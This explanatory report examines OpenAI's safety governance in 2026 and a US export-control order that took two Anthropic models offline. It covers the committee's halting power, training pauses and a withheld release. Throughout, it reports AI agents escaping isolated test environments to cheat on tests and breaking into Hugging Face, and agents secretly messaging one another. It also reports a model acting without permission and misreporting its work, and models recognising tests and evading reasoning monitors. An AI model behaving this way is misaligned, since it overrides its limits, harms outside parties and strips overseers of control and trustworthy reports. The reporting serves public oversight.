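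The California agreement is a signed memorandum between the state and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Under it, the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release" (California Attorney General, 2025). Management therefore cannot contest a halt on the grounds that the model passed the company's own tests.

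Several other terms support that power:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- When the company's directors decide a safety question, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
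- The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings, and receives whatever safety information it gets.
- The nonprofit must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

Delaware obtained similar terms. Its attorney general, Kathy Jennings, spoke of the power to "hold OpenAI accountable", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), said the committee would have a "pretty active role" under the deal.

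The wording on halting covers releases but does not mention training or internal use, where OpenAI's most serious incident of 2026 happened. The approval right may be broader, because the committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment". Whether restarting a training run needs approval depends on a contract that OpenAI has not published. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring and has reviewed the agreements clause by clause, has asked the company to release the relevant passages.

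Disputes over the California memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum's parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit, so a worried employee or customer would have to persuade one of them to act.

If the committee votes to hold back a model and the chief executive releases it anyway, the nonprofit could sue the company under the contract. Its board could also replace the company's directors, who could then replace the chief executive. Either step would need the support of people who mostly sit on both boards. The attorney general could also ask the court to make OpenAI honour the agreement. These steps might take days or weeks, with the model already public, but a court could still order the company to switch it off. The prospect of such action is probably enough to deter open defiance.

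The attorney general can insist that the safety committee keep its authority to halt a release, but the agreement does not set out when the committee must use it. The state would therefore find it much harder to act if the committee kept that authority but did not use it. In an extreme case, the state might argue that the directors had neglected their duty to the mission, but that claim would be slow and difficult to prove.

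### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to WPXI's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*. A listing would not end the California agreement, which lasts until both parties agree in writing to end it. New shareholders would not get to choose the directors, because the nonprofit has the sole power to appoint them for as long as it holds a special class of shares called Class N.

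The Class N shares are the weak point, because the nonprofit's board decides whether to give them up. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a material cut in the rights of those shares. This gives the state time to go to court but not a veto. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's powers and the committee's contract will both survive a stock market listing.

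The nonprofit's control over the company also means less when the same people sit on both boards. In September 2026 the coalition counted ten nonprofit directors, all of whom except Kolter were also directors of the company. It found that six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo, who sits on the safety committee, runs a company whose chatbot service is a major OpenAI customer.

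In 2025, the Delaware Department of Justice gave OpenAI a year to have at least two nonprofit directors, including the safety committee's chair, who were not on the company's board (*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*). The OpenAI Foundation appointed the second, Paul Christiano, in September 2026, a few weeks before the deadline. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, joined the nonprofit board and the safety committee, and is only a non-voting observer at the company.

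### Who decides under the Preparedness Framework

The committee's power is in addition to the company's ordinary process for judging models. OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and the second in April 2025. The second version sets two thresholds for each of three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

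A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It then needs adequate safeguards before release. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it could create an unprecedented kind of threat, and it then needs safeguards during development as well as before release. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

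The decision passes through three groups of people:

1. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI employees, reviews the test results and the safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI put all its safety governance under this group in 2025, with leaders who rotate yearly, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.
2. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive picks, makes the decision and can accept a risk that the advisers wanted to reduce.
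3. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The Future of Life Institute wanted OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override its advisers. The agreements with the attorneys general left that power in place but protected the directors' final check on it, which works only if the directors learn of an override and disagree with it.

The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

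This resembles the clause that Anthropic had adopted by May 2025, and OpenAI would likewise decide for itself whether its conditions were met. The committee could refuse to go along, since its authority does not depend on the thresholds. But the rule that directors must consider only the mission would not guarantee a refusal, because a director could sincerely believe that humanity is better off if OpenAI keeps up with a careless rival. The rule excludes arguments about profit but not arguments about who should lead, which are the strongest ones for racing.

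Reaching OpenAI's Critical threshold does not rule out a release. The company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *Safety overview* describes Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The April 2025 framework called for OpenAI to halt development at that level until it had worked out what safeguards a Critical model needed. OpenAI had not worked this out when Astra approached the threshold in August. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company paused some training and announced a rewrite of the framework.

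Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI was improvising safeguards when it should have been applying standards it had already written. The criticism is fair, although it is hard to write detailed controls for abilities that no model has yet shown. Improvising also meant that OpenAI set the conditions for resuming during the halt, with a finished model waiting.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules. According to the coalition, the newer framework leaves out the commitment to stop development at Critical, applies mostly to models that outsiders use, and makes outside testing optional. If this reading is right, California cannot fine OpenAI for breaking its strongest promises, which are in the earlier framework.

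### Two formal requests for delay

The clearest evidence that the committee has used its power is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit on 12 May 2026. In a passage quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee had delayed a model by asking for more information before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back.

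Kolter did not identify the two models, and there is no public account of what worried the committee or how long the delays lasted. The court did not examine the matter further because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed the case.

Kolter's testimony still has some value because he spoke under oath about a power that many people might have assumed was symbolic. The safety committee's requests for information may matter more than its formal requests, since a committee that must be satisfied before a launch can delay it by asking questions.

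Kolter described requests that the company accepted. There is no public record of the committee halting a release over management's objection, or stopping a training run. Managers may have agreed because they respect the committee, or because it has asked only for delays that did the company little harm. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which without knowing the models and dates involved.

### What reaches the committee

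The committee's members are part-time directors who rely mainly on briefings from the company they oversee. The California agreement entitles the nonprofit to staff and resources from the company at no charge, and the nonprofit's board decides how much the nonprofit needs if the two disagree. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that anyone on the nonprofit's staff works on overseeing the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and the ones it announced were for grantmaking and general operations.

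Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety". He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so he may not have been describing its full role. Still, "grantmaking organization" is an odd description of the body whose committee can halt the company's models.

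The flow of information faced its hardest test in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. As early as May, one OpenAI team had noticed that agents in supposedly separate test environments were leaving messages for one another, but it did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to a test of hacking skill and advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The break-in followed, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

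A halt at any of several points in this sequence would have prevented the break-in. No public account shows that anyone told the committee beforehand. Its briefings centred on major releases, and these models were still in training and testing, so the committee could have done its job well and still not have been told.

OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation of the incident. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman on 9 September to ask when the committee had learned of the breaches and whether the company or the board had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. He set a deadline of 24 September. The answers would show fairly directly whether the committee has pause capacity as well as stop power.

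The staff who prepare its evidence have also gone through repeated upheaval. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The company's head of safety systems announced his departure the same month.

Christiano's appointment should help, because he has the technical background to question a briefing. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He wanted the world to judge AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results".

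### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Safety staff could also give the committee evidence, if they feel able to speak. OpenAI dismissed three of them, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, at the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently.

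*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes the accounts the three gave on 8 October in social media posts and a four-page letter. Korbak said the company told him, verbally and without details, that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting work and that the IT department had not acted on her request to remove it.

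All three believed the reasons were pretexts. Korbak had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking, and he thought this was why he lost his job.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Their statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, did not name any specific act. The company told NPR, whose report KJZZ republished, that the three had broken its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators. METR declined to comment.

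Outsiders cannot settle this from what either side has published. OpenAI may have good legal reasons for keeping details private, and Wang's account confirms that she kept access to an executive's inbox after she no longer needed it. But OpenAI dismissed three prominent internal critics at once, including its main contact with the outside investigators, which invites the suspicion that their criticism played a part.

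In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, for allegedly leaking information. He says this was a pretext and that he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board, as Zvi Mowshowitz recalled in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. If employees believe him, they have a reason not to raise concerns with the directors who hold the power to order a stop.

The three researchers addressed their letter to the board, the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside assessors inside the company, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to write clear rules for working with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. Clear rules would matter most to the remaining staff, who cannot know what their colleagues did wrong.

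The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but it has not done so. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce will examine the company's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. The assessors work in a secure space on OpenAI's premises, under rules on what they may publish and how to resolve disputes. If they can take an alarming result straight to Kolter's committee, the directors will have evidence that does not pass through the managers they are supposed to check.

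## OpenAI's training pauses and delayed release in 2026

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but most of the company's publicly known pauses in 2026 applied to training and testing. These pauses began in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI also dropped a planned release in September and launched a replacement in November.

### From the July breach to the August pause

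In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in computer environments that it had tried to cut off from the internet. Agents running mostly on an unreleased research model got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to cheat on the tests. The tests had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI was not running its system for monitoring models' reasoning on these tests. It estimated that the improved version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

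A security alert exposed the agents on 19 July, and OpenAI began stopping the tests that day. It also paused every run in its research clusters that let a frontier model execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then cleared the remaining work one workload at a time. OpenAI (2026) added in a 28 July update that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model. Its products stayed available throughout.

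METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may not share their developers' goals, separately investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report on 26 August. Outsiders could therefore examine what had gone wrong, but OpenAI alone judged which research was safe to restart.

Some experts thought OpenAI should have stopped sooner. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …*, reported their view that the models behind the breach may have reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI's framework called for a pause in development. OpenAI never rated the research model Critical.

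OpenAI did act on the threshold with its next model, Astra, which had played no part in the July breach. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also promised that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed the larger stop, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's post described the pause in the past tense, but ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) presented it as upcoming. The confusion is understandable, because neither the post nor the 1 September follow-up gives the pause's start and end dates.

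Some Astra training already met the new security rules, but many other workloads stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to safer environments. The largest planned reinforcement learning run also stayed on hold while the company ran smaller ones to see how the models behaved. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. On 1 September, it was still holding back some smaller experiments. It did not describe any outside approval for the restart.

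OpenAI's posts do not name the person or committee that ordered these measures. The framework left that decision to Altman or a delegate, and Altman announced the pause himself on X, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety", which is a much looser trigger than a threshold.

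The framework's trigger for a pause was the Critical level, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted, but OpenAI confirmed that rating only on 1 September, four days after it had restarted its largest run. It is partly to the company's credit that it acted on a suspicion and did not wait for certainty. But the formal rating did not stop anything, and by the time OpenAI gave it, the company had decided that its safeguards were good enough for release.

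### What the stops cost

OpenAI has published few figures on the cost. It wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. It did estimate that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, with wide variation between workloads. (Inference is the computing used to run a model, as opposed to updating it.)

If a training run uses 1,000 chips to have a model attempt tasks, monitoring it takes about 200 more. A company with a fixed supply of chips would have to cut the monitored work by about a sixth. Over a year, that amounts to two months of work, compared with the two weeks that the pause took. Permanent monitoring may therefore delay OpenAI's work more than the pause did, and a company under competitive pressure would have a continuing reason to reduce it.

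### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical. It went first to a limited set of organisations and then, within days, to paying customers and developers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A smaller group of trusted testers had access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

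OpenAI based the release on its own tests. One test, built from the hardest problems in the July evaluation, measured whether a model would attack the surrounding systems when it could not solve its task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests that used tricks to get past its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

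In a less reassuring result, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* noted that these attacks were simulations. The two findings can both be true, because a model may behave well in the situation its developer trained and tested for and badly in another. But OpenAI designed its test around the previous incident, so the test is weak evidence about future incidents.

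### The September breach and the wider halt

The next incident came on 20 September, 17 days after the release, when an internal research model in training got past the filters that kept it offline and reached a public chatbot. The model was not GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI was preparing to launch.

OpenAI noticed the behaviour much faster than in July, when the agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems for about a week before it noticed. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reported that the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours. Staff had expected an automatic stop, and there was confusion when it never happened. If the alert was serious enough for the 30-minute rule OpenAI described in August, staff were about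 two hours late.

OpenAI stopped the run and decided not to resume training that model. It later extended the halt to all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, OpenAI would resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and completing more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. These conditions were much clearer than anything OpenAI had published about the August pause, but OpenAI would still judge whether it had met them.

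*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to pause to Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing its agents' conduct on federal websites over the summer. The agencies involved found no access to non-public information. OpenAI expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

Customers probably saw little sign of the halt. OpenAI had launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, that same week (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). Training resumed on 1 October. Exame reported an 11-day pause, which counts from the incident. If the wider halt began on 25 September, it lasted about six days.

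The public learned of the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. Researchers gave the agents code and hints to make this a harder test of the restrictions. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in a data compression tool that many other companies use, and OpenAI fixed them. OpenAI also added two independent barriers, either of which would have blocked the September access. It considered the protections sufficient but acknowledged that future models might find other gaps.

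On 22 October, METR and Redwood disclosed that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. This matters a lot for the restart because monitoring is one of the main protections OpenAI relies on.

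Outsiders also depend on the company to tell them about incidents. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* described a similar incident that OpenAI did not disclose while it dealt with the July breach. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents and was preparing a framework for disclosing such cases.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

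On 28 September, during the training halt, which did not affect GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI announced that it would not release the model in October as planned. Scripps News called this a delay, while others called it a cancellation. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), which summarised a Wall Street Journal report, said that OpenAI had given up on releasing this version but would use its base for further reinforcement learning and new models.

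Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In tests it sometimes acted without the user's permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave false accounts of what it had done. It deceived users more often than its predecessor did.

OpenAI had improved the model by making it less likely to give up on hard tasks, which caused part of the problem. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. The agents behind the July breach had also been persistent. Customers pay for models that finish long jobs alone, so the pressure to make models more persistent will probably continue.

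This is the clearest public example of safety concerns stopping an OpenAI launch, since it has a named model, a planned date and stated reasons. The reasons came from OpenAI's own tests, which outsiders know only from the company's description.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6.1 Astra, on 17 November, alongside the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. This was two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra's planned launch, depending on when in October that would have been. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reported that both new models were at the Critical level for hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first public model at the High level for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters.

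The evidence that the new model overcame its predecessor's faults is mixed. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that the models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, though, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to its coding agent that substantially reduce these omissions. According to passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted from the system card, a document that OpenAI publishes with each major model, GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests and in some of them was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Good test results are less informative when a model recognises the tests, and OpenAI uses those results to decide whether to release a model.

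### Could a safety pause hide a weak model?

A company whose new model disappoints could announce a safety delay and look responsible for doing so. Sceptics could cite GPT-6 Astra's benchmark results as grounds for this suspicion. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm quoted by Willison (2026), gave the model 61 points on its general intelligence index at launch, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra also trailed Meta's new Muse Spark 1.3.

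But OpenAI was concerned about hacking, and Astra was a large advance in that area. In expert-led tests, it found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a complete attack. OpenAI also released Astra within four weeks, which would be unlikely if the company were embarrassed by the model.

The training halts are even harder to explain as a cover story. They affected OpenAI's most capable models together, including its largest planned run, and would have been a very expensive way to hide one weak product. Hugging Face had disclosed the July intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI acknowledged its part, so the incident was real.

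GPT-6.1 Astra is the least certain case. It reportedly wrote better than earlier models and managed long tasks with less help, and a company looking for a flattering excuse would be unlikely to announce that its model deceives people. But the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when OpenAI had some reason to look careful.

A model that acts without permission and misreports its work is also a bad product, so OpenAI might have held it back for commercial reasons alone. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a launch, but weak evidence that the company would hold back a dangerous model that customers loved. The Astra delay in August comes closer to that situation, because OpenAI waited despite strong commercial reasons to release it quickly.

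### Did OpenAI's internal authority work?

The most favourable reading is that OpenAI's leaders saw a danger and used their power to stop. The 7 August decision best supports this reading, because Astra had harmed nobody and the evidence was preliminary. OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra before that model caused any public harm. Between July and September, detection time fell from about a week to minutes. In August, OpenAI adopted clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it, and it wants severe alerts eventually to trigger an automatic shutdown.

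The less favourable reading is that OpenAI's biggest pauses came after harm and depended on its leaders' discretion. The company halted its research runs in July only after agents had broken into another company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that staff had seen suspicious activity in June and let the test continue. In September, an agent again got online before OpenAI stopped work on its other top models. The company told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That is hard to reconcile with its 1 September post, which describes the two-week pause as coming after the incident and intended to harden the training infrastructure.

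Altman gave a broader reason in an interview with TIME. He said the most capable models had shown "various degrees of misalignment" while advancing faster than the company expected, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. His explanation is probably true, but it makes the decision depend even more on the judgement of a few people.

Stopping after an accident can be good safety practice. Aviation regulators ground aircraft after crashes, which is one reason flying is safe. But the regulator also decides when the aircraft can fly again, whereas OpenAI wrote its own conditions for resuming and judged that it had met them. Every stop ended fairly soon, at modest cost to a company of OpenAI's size, and no public account describes a disagreement between its safety staff and its leaders over when to resume. The events of 2026 therefore show that OpenAI can stop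 when its leaders want to, but almost nothing about what would happen if safety staff wanted a six-month halt and the leaders did not.

The US government did not intend to decide for companies whether to pause. After meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping in the week of the September halt, Trump agreed to share information about AI dangers with China but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

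### What rivals did

Altman wrote on 18 August that the field would have to agree on shared standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". Anthropic and Meta also disclosed hacks by their own models that summer, but according to ABC News, only OpenAI's model had escaped from a closed test. In the other cases, the developers had given the model internet access, sometimes by accident.

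Anthropic's halt to its riskier reinforcement learning probably overlapped with OpenAI's in August, but neither company presented the halts as coordinated. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, noted that Altman and Amodei both called for slower development in September. When Anthropic delayed its next model in November, OpenAI had been training again for weeks.

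Meanwhile, competitors kept releasing models. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reported that after GPT-6 Astra's release, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed it on Artificial Analysis's index at a lower price, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat it on some coding benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Astra then scored 62 on the current version of the index, between Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Fable 5.2 at 65. The pauses may well have weakened OpenAI's position, but it was clearly still competitive afterwards. This weakens the argument that any company that stops alone will be left behind, at least for stops that last weeks. It is not much evidence about the effects of a stop of six months or a year.

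### Staff doubts at OpenAI and Anthropic

A week after the release of GPT-6.2, Axios published *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026). It reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

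OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

The account gives no figure for "many," and worried employees are probably more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But it is consistent with what both companies had already disclosed, and OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra for similar reasons two months earlier.

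Anthropic's point about internal use seems right. The models behind OpenAI's July and September breaches were mostly unreleased, and withholding them from customers did not prevent either breach. Keeping the best models internal would also let fewer outsiders test them. For the employees who want training to stop, a decision not to release would allow the more dangerous part of the work to continue.

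## The June 2026 US order that took two Anthropic models offline

OpenAI and Anthropic decided when to end the halts they had placed on their own models, but for 18 days in June 2026, the US government made that decision for Anthropic. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department used export controls and did not need an AI safety law. This was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

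### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to organisations in Project Glasswing, the programme through which it had shared Mythos Preview.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had notified officials of the launch several times and that they had not objected. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* quotes people who said that Commerce Department agencies had tested and approved Fable days before its release.

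But other officials already distrusted Anthropic, as *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) explains. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

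A report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, triggered the order. Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards against hacking requests and had told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. At least five other companies also contacted officials, Axios reported.

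Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. At 1 pm, according to an Anthropic source, they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a threat to national security but giving no details. The deadline came in a phone call and expired before there was a written order, so the company was still free to refuse, though some accounts describe the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to obey the order. The written order arrived by letter at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users lost access by about 10 pm.

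Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which required Anthropic "until further notice" to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut out Americans too.

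The shutdown was global partly because Anthropic's sign-up process could not verify customers' nationality. With such checks, its American customers could have kept using Fable. A similar order would disrupt much less service at a company that had them, and lawyers have since advised businesses to consider them.

Unlike most of the companies' own halts, the order restricted internal use, because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. But its terms did not stop American employees from using the models and did not mention training, so Anthropic could have continued building a successor with whichever staff were still allowed to work on it.

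### How export control law could stop a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. Until June 2026, the system's main effect on AI was to restrict sales of advanced chips.

The law applies to people inside the United States through a rule on "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country, BIS treats this as an export to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residency. Letting an Indian engineer read controlled source code in a San Francisco office therefore counts as an export to India. The rule exempts lawful permanent residents, but many AI researchers are in the country on temporary visas.

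BIS usually changes its controls by publishing a regulation that applies to everyone, but it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires that company to have a licence for a particular item. BIS had previously used such letters to block chip sales to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a power in the 2018 Act to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that an expert told Reuters the department had never used this power before. The second was section 744.22 of the export regulations, which covers items that might reach the military intelligence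 services of certain countries.

To apply these powers to a customer typing a question into Fable, the department needed three things to be true:

1. The model is something the regulations control. The best candidate is the weights, but Lutnick's letter was about the models. Mayer Brown found no earlier case in which the department had treated a model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. A Biden-era rule would have covered weights, but the Trump administration dropped it in 2025.
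2. Giving someone access to the model is an export. Customers send text and get text back, while the weights stay on the company's servers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had treated the remote use of software as outside its rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that many legislators thought the law did not already cover it.
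3. Access creates an unacceptable risk of military intelligence use. BIS applies section 744.22 to about ten countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Lutnick's order applied to every country, so it also kept out Canadians and Germans.

The second point is the hardest for the government. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible defence based on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the regulations let companies give foreign staff a program's object code, the form that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can slowly reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably does not make access to a model a controlled release.

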